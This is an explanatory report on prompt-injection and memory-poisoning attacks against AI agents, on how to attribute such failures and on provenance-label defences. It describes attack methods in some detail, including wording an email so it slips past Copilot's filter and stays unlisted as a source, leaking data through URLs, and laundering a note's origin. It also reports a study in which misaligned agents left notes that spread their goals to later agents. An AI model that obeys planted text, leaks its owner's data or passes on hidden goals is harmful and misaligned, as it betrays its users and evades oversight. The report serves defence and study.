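EchoLeak was a vulnerability that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak its user's private data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an attacker could send an employee a long email covering many topics, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it for an ordinary question. The email's instructions would then make Copilot find the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address. The employee's browser would automatically contact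 that address, sending the information to the attacker.

The email got past Microsoft's prompt-injection filter because it was worded as advice to the employee and never mentioned AI. It also included an instruction to the reader not to refer to it, so that Copilot wouldn't list it as a source. Ravia's team at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it a "real-world" exploit in its subtitle. The flaw was in a real product, but Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected.

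The attack meets the first four conditions. The fifth is less clear, because Copilot was allowed to read the data and write an answer, but the attackers had to get around Microsoft's restrictions, which were meant to stop its answers from sending data to outside websites. In the rent theft, by contrast, the bank's policy allowed the payment.

EchoLeak didn't need long-term memory either. But the email would have stayed in the employee's mailbox, where Copilot could have found it again in later conversations. Clearing Copilot's memory wouldn't have prevented this. If an agent searches its owner's inbox, a malicious email there can have some of the same effects as a poisoned memory.

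### Code that an agent was asked to check

The AI Now Institute's Friendly Fire demonstration also did its harm within one session. Claude Code and Codex were reviewing a software library for security flaws when text that the institute had spread across the library's source code led them to run the attacker's program. The institute didn't need to change the agents' settings files or add any plugins.

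The attack depended on how much freedom the user had given the agent. The Hacker News (2026) reports that both agents were in modes that run a command without asking the user when a classifier judges it safe. Running the program was within the agents' permissions in those modes, so the demonstration meets all five conditions. A user who had to approve every command could have refused to run the program.

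OpenAI's reviewer for Codex blocked nearly all harmful injections in the company's own tests, but the demonstrated attack got past it. This suggests that a high average score may offer little protection against an attack designed for a particular task. The attack also worked on four versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199, and on three Claude models.

In Friendly Fire, as in the Cline case, the attacker needs the agent only to start the attacker's program, which can then do further damage without any decision by the model. A more recent report, *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026), similarly describes agents that ran malicious software because of an AGENTS.md file, which gives programming agents instructions about a project.

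### A false memory in Gemini

Researchers have also planted text in the long-term memory of real products. In February 2025, Johann Rehberger showed on his security blog, Embrace The Red, how a document could make Google's Gemini save false facts about its user. Gemini normally avoided using sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while reading outside material. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a way around this restriction.

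The document told Gemini to end its summary with a question, and to save certain facts if the user answered it. When the user said yes, Gemini treated this as a request to save the facts and did so. Gemini could then use them in later conversations, and when Rehberger asked for his age, it gave the false age from the document. MPBench later tested the same method under the name "conditional command".

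Rehberger reported the problem to Google in December 2024. Google considered the likelihood and impact low, and left open whether it would fix the problem. It had some grounds for this view, since the user had to upload a malicious document and keep talking to Gemini, which displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it used the memory tool.

Under the definition, Google's low rating for impact is also understandable. The planted text reached Gemini's memory and caused a false answer, but Gemini did nothing harmful with its permissions. Google rated the impact well before November 2026, when Gemini's Task mode began to pay bills. Rehberger's test doesn't show whether the method still works, but if it does, a false note about a payee could now cost a user money.

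### From a web page to a stolen booking

Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes an October 2025 demonstration in which a false memory led to a harmful action. The researchers used Amazon Bedrock Agents to build a travel assistant that could book and cancel trips, read web pages and remember its users between sessions.

In their scenario, an attacker persuades the user to show the assistant a web page about national parks. The page contains hidden instructions aimed at the model that will later summarise the session, so the assistant answers the user's question normally. When the session ends, the summarising model copies the hidden instructions into its summary as if they were one of the conversation's goals. Bedrock saves the summary to memory and includes it in the assistant's standing instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep these memories for up to a year.

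Several days later, the user returned and asked for a flight. The assistant booked it correctly but also sent the booking details to the attacker, with no sign of this in its reply. It sent them by using its web-reading tool to request a URL on the attacker's server, with the details included in the URL.

This meets all five conditions, and the harm came in a later session than the planted text. The assistant had permission to request web pages, and it could leak data this way because every request also sends something to the server. Its owner probably thought of this permission as read-only. Unit 42 recommends restricting which websites such a tool can contact, which would have stopped the booking details from leaking.

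The researchers had left Bedrock's protections against prompt injection switched off. Amazon told them that switching these on would be an effective defence, and Unit 42 agrees that they can stop this particular attack. Unit 42 doesn't regard the problem as a flaw in Bedrock, because any agent that reads outside text could have it. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence is possible on a commercial platform, but not that it would succeed against a well-protected agent.

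### When a program writes the false note

In MemoryTrap, Cisco's attack on Claude Code, installing a malicious software package ran a script that wrote the attacker's text into the agent's memory file, according to a summary on daily.dev. The model read the text in its own notes at the start of the next session. The attack didn't require the model to read a deceptive document and decide to save part of it.

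The note could then make Claude Code choose insecure packages or write passwords into a program's code. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), the Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that one poisoned memory could also spread to other users and to subagents, which a main agent starts to handle parts of a task. According to Cisco, Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 to remove the capability that the attack used.

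An attacker whose script is already running on someone's computer may not need to deceive an agent, because the script could steal the user's keys directly. But the agent will still follow a false note even after the user deletes the package and replaces every key. Only what the agent does after the note is planted can be a double-agent attack, as in the case where a thief breaks into the server that stores the rent assistant's memory.

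Whether MemoryTrap meets the fifth condition depends on what the agent does with the note. If the agent only gives the user bad advice, the case is like recommendation poisoning. If it installs an insecure package or adds a weakness to the user's code, it has used its permissions against its owner.

### How common is the full pattern?

The table compares the eight cases with the five conditions and adds a column for harm that appears in a later session. For Cline, it covers only the hijacking of the sorting agent, not the release that followed.

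| Case | Genuine credential | Attacker lacks it and leaves agent unchanged | Planted text reaches agent | Text causes action | Permitted but unwanted action | Effect in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Used on real targets** | | | | | | |
| Recommendation poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a click | Not measured | No, only advice | Intended |
| Cline's sorting agent | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
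| Meta's support assistant | Yes | Yes | No, an ordinary request | No | Yes | No |
| **Demonstrations** | | | | | | |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Possible, through the mailbox |
| Friendly Fire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemini's memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only a false answer | Yes |
| Travel assistant on Bedrock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MemoryTrap | Yes | Yes | Yes, through a script | Yes | Depends on the action | Yes |

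Two demonstrations clearly meet all five conditions, and the attack on Cline's sorting agent probably does too. Only the Bedrock demonstration includes every step of the longer pattern, in which an agent saves an outsider's text and harms its owner in a later session. It targeted a test assistant with its protections off. None of the three attacks on real targets is a confirmed example of this pattern.

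The reported losses don't establish that double-agent attacks have caused large-scale harm. The only large count of victims comes from Meta, where a missing check was to blame. The value of the stolen usernames is alleged, and the Cline release mainly installed a program users hadn't asked for. Microsoft didn't measure whether recommendation poisoning had caused any losses.

These eight cases are among the best documented, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks happen. Researchers also have good reason to publish as many demonstrations as they can. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in different ways within ten days in July 2026, and one of them used poisoned memory.

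Successful attacks may also be harder to find than failed or conspicuous ones. The Cline release appeared in a public registry, and the people who attacked Meta posted a video of their method and defaced well-known accounts. Microsoft advises security teams to look for promotional requests by searching links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". An email that gives a false account number for the landlord could omit those words, and the resulting payment would appear only in the owner's records.

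## Telling a poisoned agent from a faulty model

Suppose the assistant pays the stranger in April, and the owner finds out when the landlord complains. April's log shows a request to pay the rent, a payment of $1,400 and a message saying the rent was sent. Either a false note in the assistant's memory or a faulty model, such as one with a backdoor or an unwanted goal learned in training, could explain this log.

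The two causes need different remedies. The company behind the assistant has to retrain or replace a faulty model, while someone has to find and delete a false note. If the company replaces the model but leaves the note, the new model may read it and pay the stranger in May.

There may also be more than two possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial firm whose assistant promotes a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a false entry in the firm's document store, a prompt injection, a model update or weak payment controls. In their example the cause is the training data, and the firm helps to establish this by showing that the suspicious document-store entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour.

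### A false policy in a shared store

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this confusion, which they call the "Misattribution Gap". One agent gathers data for a company's reports, a second analyses it and a third writes the final text. All three search a shared store of 90 genuine documents. An attacker who can upload documents but cannot access the models or their instructions adds one false policy. It leads the agents to include customers' ID numbers in reports where privacy rules forbid them.

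The policy's origin disappears in stages. The store saves the document without recording who supplied it, so it has the same standing as the genuine policies. (The researchers also tested a label that stays with uploaded documents.) In later sessions, the agents find the policy when they search for the subject they are working on, and they follow it. The system then saves their reports to the store, where the reports can make the practice look normal.

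The researchers tested 70 false policies, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. They ran the agents with and without each policy and measured the difference in the rate of harmful output. For five policies the difference was zero, because the main test model, gpt-oss-20b, put the forbidden data in its reports even without the policy. An investigator would have been right to blame the model in those cases. The other 65 policies raised the rate by an average of 69 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, and by 51 to 64 points on four other models.

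The measured rate of harm depends heavily on the counting method. A search for the forbidden field's name found it in 19 per cent of outputs, while a language model acting as judge classified 88 per cent as harmful. The judge also counted reports that conveyed the identifier without naming the field.

In 59 of the 65 cases, gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning cited the false policy as its authority. That is a strong clue for an investigator who reads the reasoning, but because the policy looks genuine, the investigator still has to ask the company whether it issued the policy.

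### Blaming the model from a transcript

The researchers ran three methods from Who&When, a project on tracing failures in groups of agents, on 64 confirmed cases. One method attributed all 64 cases to the model. Another attributed 32 to memory and 32 to the model, and the third returned "memory_ambiguous" every time. So the study's headline claim, that the attribution system always identified the model as the cause, is true of only one method. Ahad and colleagues expect an organisation with an ambiguous answer to retrain the model by default, but it could just as well check the memory.

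Every case in this test was a memory attack, so the result doesn't measure how well any method tells a memory attack from a faulty model. A method that always answered "model" would fail every case here, even though it would be correct on every case in a set of faulty models. Who&When was also originally meant for a different purpose, finding which agent made a mistake and when.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the whole approach because, they argue, someone who only reads a finished transcript can't separate the cause of a failure from something that happened alongside it. The method that attributed the failure to the model every time uses the log to infer what would have happened otherwise, without rerunning anything.

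Ahad and colleagues warn that if a company retrains its model, the violations could stop and then return because the false policy is still in the store. They didn't test retraining, though, and Patlan and colleagues found that extra training can teach a model to disregard false memories. Even if retraining worked, the next model could still read the false policy.

### What the theorem rules out

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that the two causes can look identical. Let $f$ be a sound model, $M$ the genuine documents, $m^*$ the false policy and $L_1, \ldots, L_T$ the logs of $T$ sessions. Their theorem amounts to the claim that some misaligned model $f'$ exists for which

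$$P(L_1, \ldots, L_T \mid f,\ M \cup \{m^*\}) = P(L_1, \ldots, L_T \mid f',\ M)$$

In the proof, harmless filler replaces the false policy, and the agents' searches return it in the same places. A hypothetical faulty model then replaces the sound one. It leaks customer numbers by itself, as often as the sound model did under the false policy.

However, the logs in the proof include the text that the agents retrieved, and the filler differs from the policy, so the two sets of logs would match exactly only if they left that text out. The proof allows for this difference on the grounds that nothing in the log marks the policy as false. But someone who read the log could still find the policy and ask the compliance department about it.

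Ahad and colleagues also conclude that no examination of the model, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, could distinguish the cases. This doesn't follow either, because $f$ and $f'$ are different models. With no false policy in the store, $f'$ still leaks customer numbers and $f$ normally doesn't. A model that behaves well in such a test may still have a backdoor.

The theorem holds for an investigator who has only a record of the agent's actions. An investigator who can rerun the task can also remove the false policy and see whether the harm recurs. It should stop if the policy was the cause and continue if the model was. The definition of a double-agent attack uses the same comparison to establish that planted text caused an action.

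### Removing one record at a time

Ahad and colleagues turn this comparison into a procedure called counterfactual testing:

1. Rerun the failed task three times with the memory unchanged. If the harm appears in fewer than two runs, stop, because there is no stable failure to explain.
2. Sort the stored records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Remove the first record and rerun the task three times. If the harm now appears in fewer than two runs, name that record as the cause.
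4. Otherwise put the record back and repeat step 3 with the next one.
5. If no removal stops the harm, report that the test found no single cause.

Suppose the rent assistant has three notes: the amount and due date, the stranger's account number listed as the landlord's, and the owner's preference for short messages. The investigator works on a copy of the system with a simulated bank.

| Memory during the rerun | Runs that pay the stranger | Result |
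|---|---|---|
| All three notes | 3 of 3 | The failure is repeatable |
| Without the amount and due date | 3 of 3 | Put the note back |
| Without the account number | 0 of 3 | This note is the cause |

The test ends after nine runs and never reaches the third note. If a faulty model always paid the stranger, the test would take twelve runs and find no cause among the notes. The same could happen if the stranger's email were still in the copied inbox, because the assistant could find the false number there. The investigator therefore has to remove the email along with the note.

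In the study, the procedure found the right record in 21 of 25 attacks. The published detection rate of 87.5 per cent leaves out one attack whose harm didn't recur in the reruns. The procedure raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, though a method with a true false-alarm rate of 19 per cent would also raise none about one time in 20.

These results come from the sixth round of tests, the first to meet all the researchers' criteria. Between rounds, the team increased the number of reruns for some models and replaced one of the false policies. In earlier rounds the procedure found between 76 and 84 per cent of the attacks, and two rounds had a false alarm. The same team wrote the attacks and designed the procedure. Nearly all the tests used one combination of agent software and document store, although four of five policies also worked in a small trial with different agent software.

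In three of the four misses, gpt-oss-20b kept putting patient identifiers in its reports after the researchers removed the false policy. The researchers attribute this to medical vocabulary that had built up in earlier reports. An investigator who took the result as proof of a faulty model would have left the false policy in the store.

The study describes no test on a deliberately misaligned model, which matters because a faulty model may misbehave only some of the time. Suppose a model sends the rent to the wrong account in 70 per cent of runs, whatever its memory contains. The chance that at least two of three runs go wrong is

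$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

Removing an innocent note would therefore seem to stop the harm about 22 per cent of the time. With three innocent notes, the chance of blaming at least one of them is $1 - 0.784^3$, or about 52 per cent. Increasing the number of runs per note from three to 21 would reduce that chance to about 8 per cent.

### When several records share the blame

Removing one record at a time also fails when two records contain the same falsehood, as they would if the assistant had saved April's payment as a success. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, measure a record's influence in a way that makes the problem easy to see. In simplified form, the influence of record $m$ in memory $M$ is

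$$I(m) = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{m\})$$

where $h$ is 1 if the agent does harm and 0 if it doesn't. A single false note has an influence of $1 - 0 = 1$. When there are two, each has an influence of $1 - 1 = 0$, and both look innocent.

Testing pairs of records would solve this case, but 90 records make 4,005 pairs, and the number of possible combinations doubles with every added record. A quicker first step would be to rerun the task with no memory. If the harm stops, the cause probably involves the memory, and the investigator can restore it one part at a time.

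Another option is to divide the blame. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns individual steps of a task and uses Shapley values to handle steps that act together. A Shapley value is the average difference one factor makes when all the factors are added in every possible order. The two notes would each get half the blame, since whichever is added first causes the harm and the second adds nothing. Shah has validated the method only on artificial cases with known causes.

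Tan and colleagues combine influence with a second score for records that contradict others on similar subjects. Their test attacks succeeded 50 to 83 per cent of the time before any records were removed. Removing records by influence alone reduced the success rate to 28–48 per cent, and using both scores reduced it to 0–10 per cent.

The combined method worked when false records made up 15 to 20 per cent of the memory. When they made up about a quarter, 40 to 87 per cent of attacks still succeeded after the clean-up, because the false records supported one another and no longer stood out. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier version of the whole memory in such cases.

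### When the model wrote the false record

Sometimes both the memory and a model are at fault. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) studied misaligned agents that couldn't yet act on a goal and left notes about it for later agents. The researchers used instructions to make 11 models misaligned, then gave the resulting memory to an agent without those instructions. The second agent carried out the goal in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions had stated the goal, and in 18 per cent when the instructions had described only the first agent's values.

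No outsider planted these notes, so this isn't a double-agent attack. Counterfactual testing could identify the note as the cause of the second agent's action, but deleting it wouldn't stop the first agent from writing another. Removing the memory tool wasn't enough either, because agents left notes in ordinary files instead, and 11 per cent of runs still succeeded.

An investigator who finds a false note therefore also needs to know which agent wrote it and what that agent had read. If the stranger's account number was in an email that the assistant had just opened, the email is the likely source. If the number appeared nowhere in the context, the model may be faulty.

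### What the owner has to log

A useful rerun has to start from the same conditions as the original failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent that used no language model and whose tools failed at random. They restored each of 24 saved states several times, and the copies of each state always agreed with one another. But the copies differed from the original run for 9 of the states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference.

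The differences never changed the final score in this test, but they show why an investigator should compare reruns with the original run as well as with each other. Exact replay may be impossible when a company runs the model on its own servers. If so, the investigator has to repeat each version of the task and compare how often the harm occurs.

Ordinary logs may also fail to show that the agent read a memory. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, notes that a log of tool calls shows a memory being read only if the agent used a tool to fetch it. In one set of tests on GPT-4.1, the log showed the retrieval in all 80 successful attacks where the agent fetched the record itself, but in none of the 141 where the surrounding program supplied it. OpenClaw and Hermes both load some notes automatically, so a tool log alone could miss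 the note that misdirected the rent. Existing software-monitoring standards provide a way to record such reads as separate events.

Some evidence also disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the context is usually lost after each request unless the system logs it, that memory keeps changing, and that the provider may update the model before anyone investigates. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts on what to record when an agent is compromised. Their list includes messages, reasoning, the origin of outside data, changes to memory, tool calls and the identity the agent used. For the rent theft, an investigator would need at least the following:

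| Evidence | Use in the investigation |
|---|---|
| The full context before each step | Check whether the model had read the false account number |
| Every memory write, with its author and source | Trace the note to the stranger's email and find copies |
| Every memory read, including automatic loading | Decide which notes to remove first |
| Dated copies of the memory | Recreate April's conditions or restore an earlier version |
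| The model's version and settings | Rerun the task on the same model |
| Tool calls and their results | Replay the email search and simulate the payment |

Pustozerova and colleagues recommend storing such records where nobody can alter them unnoticed, since a compromised agent might change its own logs. Detailed logs also contain private data, so the owner has to limit who can read them.

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems, with the first of these rules due to apply in December 2027. The logs must be kept for at least six months, but the Act doesn't specifically require a record of memory writes. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If the assistant saved a false note in March and first used it in October, the log of the original email could be gone.

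## Defences that track where a text came from

A record of where the account number came from helps the owner find the false note after a theft. A program could also check that record before the payment, and refuse to send the rent to an account that appears only in a stranger's email. This approach, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. The program labels every piece of data, works out the label of anything made from that data, and checks the labels before a sensitive action.

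### Labels and how they combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the idea to AI agents. In its simplest form, a label is either trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$). The owner's request is trusted and an outsider's email is untrusted. If a program makes a new text $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

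where $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of the two labels, so $T \sqcup U = U$.

Language models make this tracking harder because it is difficult to tell which parts of the context influenced a reply. The cautious solution is to give the reply the least trusted label of anything the model read. After ten messages from the owner and one email from a stranger, everything the model writes is labelled untrusted, even if the email had no effect on it.

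A policy sets the labels that each action requires. For a payment, it could be

$$\text{allow pay} \iff \ell_{call} \sqcup \ell_{to} \sqcup \ell_{amount} = T$$

Here $\ell_{call}$ is the label of the context in which the model decided to pay, and the other two are the labels of the payee and the amount. An ordinary program makes this check, and the result doesn't depend on how genuine the email looks, so better wording doesn't help the attacker.

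Labels can also record who may read a text. If the owner and the landlord may both read the tenancy agreement, but only the owner may read the bank statement, then only the owner may read a summary of both. If a planted instruction told the agent to email that summary to a fake "accounts department", a system that checks the recipient against the label would block the email.

### The rent payment with and without a label

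Suppose the stranger's email arrives in March and the owner asks for the rent to be paid in April.

| Step | No label on the stored number | Label stored with the number |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the email | The number enters the context | The number enters the context as untrusted |
| It saves a note | The note looks like any other | The note is untrusted too |
| A new session starts in April | The program loads the note as the assistant's own memory | The program loads the note with its label |
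| The assistant proposes the payment | The payee counts as trusted | The payee is untrusted |
| The program checks the policy | The stranger gets $1,400 | The program blocks the payment or asks the owner |

Without labels showing where each remembered note came from, the program has to either trust all the notes, which lets the theft succeed, or trust none of them, which stops the assistant from using an account number that the owner typed in January.

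The labelled version would also block the payment if the email really came from the landlord. The label shows that an outsider supplied the number, but not whether the number is correct. To pay, the assistant has to get the number from the owner or from another source trusted under the policy, such as the bank's list of payees.

### Planning without reading the email

Under this policy, an assistant that has read one untrusted email can no longer make any payment, even to an account the owner typed in. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, both from 2025, avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models, as the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

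*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL does this. A privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside text, and writes a short Python program. For the rent, the program might find the landlord's latest email, have a second, quarantined model extract the account number, and pay $1,400 to that account. The quarantined model reads the email but can't use any tools. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on.

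If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, the assistant can't follow it, because the program has no step for forwarding email. But this protects only the sequence of steps. The stranger's email changes only the number that the quarantined model extracts. To stop the rent theft, CaMeL also needs a policy that accepts a payee only from a trusted source.

FIDES lets the planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or read the text itself, which makes its context untrusted from then on. The planning model can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes or no answer, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker then controls at most one bit of what the planning model sees,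 and a policy can allow that bit to influence actions that free text is not allowed to influence.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. These counts omit cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with the checks on.

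Despite the zero, this version of FIDES could still allow the rent theft. The researchers say their test policies don't check the arguments passed to tools, so the assistant could pass the stranger's number to the payment tool in an unopened variable. The omitted cases also include attacks that changed a text without changing the agent's steps, much as the stranger's email does. Blocking the theft requires the $\ell_{to}$ term in the payment policy above.

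The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Policy checks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels | On | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | On | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the tasks that simple labelling had lost, but nearly half of the banking tasks still failed. Many failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the agent could not schedule a payment after reading the file. Other failures came from the model mishandling variables, which stronger models do less often. With OpenAI's o1 as the planner, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

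CaMeL has a similar drawback. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, in which several agents share professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without any policies, and a rent assistant would need its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching these checks on halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks that CaMeL completes.

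Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider such comparisons unfair to labels because many real agents stop to ask for approval before a consequential action. They instead counted the tasks that agents finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every such action finished 24.3 per cent of tasks alone, while FIDES finished 50.1 per cent. Labels therefore save work for owners whose agents already ask about everything, but owners whose agents never ask would still see fewer tasks completed.

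### Successors and a first product

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, extended FIDES into a system called Prudentia. Prudentia gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid opening variables unnecessarily. With o3-mini, it finished 59.1 per cent of tasks without asking for approval. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks.

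Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so an owner who endorsed the stranger's message would make the false account number trusted. For payments, it would be safer to check the number elsewhere and then endorse only the number.

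Garby and colleagues address errors in the tracking itself. CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If a secret determines that the program doesn't change a variable, the unchanged value reveals the secret but is still labelled public. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language to close such gaps, and proved in the proof checker Lean that its tracking is sound for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, even though the agent's own checks were always on. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

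CaMeL is also limited because its policies apply to one moment at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that they can't naturally express a requirement about a whole task, such as that the assistant must eventually pay the rent. It uses temporal logic instead, a notation for statements about what happens over time.

Microsoft announced in May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, that FIDES was now part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers can use FIDES to label content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. According to Microsoft's documentation, the labels carry over automatically through tool calls, and the program checks the policy before a sensitive tool runs.

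### Where labels get lost

Garby and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on tracking holds only as far as the tracking reaches. Tracking can end where one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it included the database's text in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

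Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent with no protection, 0.2 per cent with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with the two channels. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without protection, although the researchers caution that attacks tailored to the model might still work.

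Labels can also disappear between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES on their false company policies in 110 combinations of policy and model. In the first session, it blocked the attack in 99 of the 101 combinations where the policy could do harm. But it kept its labels in the session's working memory, so the stored documents had no labels when the next session began, and the attack succeeded in all 101. The other nine combinations did no harm in either session, so the researchers report the label as lost in 101 of 110 cases.

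The version they tested has this gap, but information-flow control can cover storage. In Costa and colleagues' formal model of FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage gets a label, which stays attached when the data is read later.

Ahad and colleagues closed the gap by saving the label next to the document in the document store. If a document was labelled external, their program deleted any phrases in it that told agents to include particular fields. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks, or 98 of the 101 that could do harm. A note listing the stranger's account as the landlord's would pass through unchanged because it contains no such instruction. To stop the rent theft, the program would have to check the stored label when the assistant tries to pay.

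Deleting phrases also worked badly on some medical records. In another test, every label survived, but two of the four models still put forbidden patient identifiers in their reports in 15 of 16 cases. The researchers again blame medical vocabulary in earlier reports.

### Three ways to hide an origin

A stored label is useful only if it stays with the information when the wording changes. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which an outsider's text can lose its apparent origin. All three could happen to the rent assistant:

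- **The agent rewrites it.** The assistant turns the stranger's email into a note of its own, which reads like the rest of its memory.
- **A trusted tool repeats it.** The stranger sends the owner a payment of one cent with a false notice in the reference field. The bank's statement tool is trustworthy, but it returns the stranger's words.
- **Several false sources agree.** The stranger sends the same number from several addresses, so that it looks confirmed.

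Many defences decide whether to trust a note when the agent is about to use it, based on its wording or its lineage, meaning the recorded links back to the texts it came from. Louck argues that neither is safe to rely on if the attacker can alter it. Once the assistant has paraphrased the stranger's email and the link to the email is gone, the note can look exactly like an honest one. A check that uses only the wording and the links can then stop the attack only by blocking the honest note too, which is the same kind of limit that Fei and colleagues proved for permissions. In Louck's formal model, a program found a three-step violation in which the agent stores an outsider's text, paraphrases it and acts on it.

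In Louck's experiments, a language model rated each note for malice from 0 to 100. With a threshold that let every legitimate action through, 25.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The only threshold that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action. A strict lineage check, which distrusted any note of unclear origin, stopped the paraphrased notes but allowed 74 per cent of the attacks that came through a trusted tool.

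The argument applies only to lineage records that an attacker can break or make inaccurate. Louck accepts that it does not apply to a record tied permanently to the true origin, and regards such a record as a version of the proposed solution.

### Fixing a note's authority when the agent writes it

In Louck's solution, a monitor outside the model sets each note's authority, meaning what the note may be used for, when the agent saves it. This authority depends on the channel the text came through. Information from the owner or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, while an outsider's text can't support any consequential action. A note made from several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one, and rewording the note later can't raise it.

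The assistant could therefore save the stranger's number in March, but it could never choose a payee based on that note alone, however often it rewrote the note. This defence is less restrictive than locking the memory files, which also prevented agents from recording legitimate updates.

Such a payment can go ahead if at least two independent trusted sources, such as a company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank, give the same account number. Otherwise, the owner can approve the exact payment. That approval names the payee and the amount and works only once, so an attacker can't change the account number afterwards or reuse the approval.

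Across eight models, attacks that hid their origin succeeded 68 per cent of the time against an undefended agent, 47 per cent against a lineage check and 0 per cent against Louck's monitor. In another test, the monitor ran on top of Mem0, which rewrites notes as it stores them. Attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 50 per cent of the time, while all 96 attempts against the monitor failed.

Louck also reports a 68 per cent success rate for attacks on defences in the style of CaMeL and FIDES. But the benchmark didn't run either system. It used a simple rule that trusted everything in memory, so the figure reflects that assumption and doesn't measure how well CaMeL or FIDES works.

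The monitor allowed every legitimate action that two trusted sources supported. It always asked the user first when a legitimate action was supported only by an outsider's text. This would happen, for example, if an honest landlord announced a new account by email.

### What the proofs cover

Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach. The model had three memory entries, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. Across its 3,270 reachable states, no outsider's note caused a consequential action without enough trusted sources or the user's approval. When Louck removed the labels set when an entry is written, TLC found a state in which one did, so the labels are necessary in this model.

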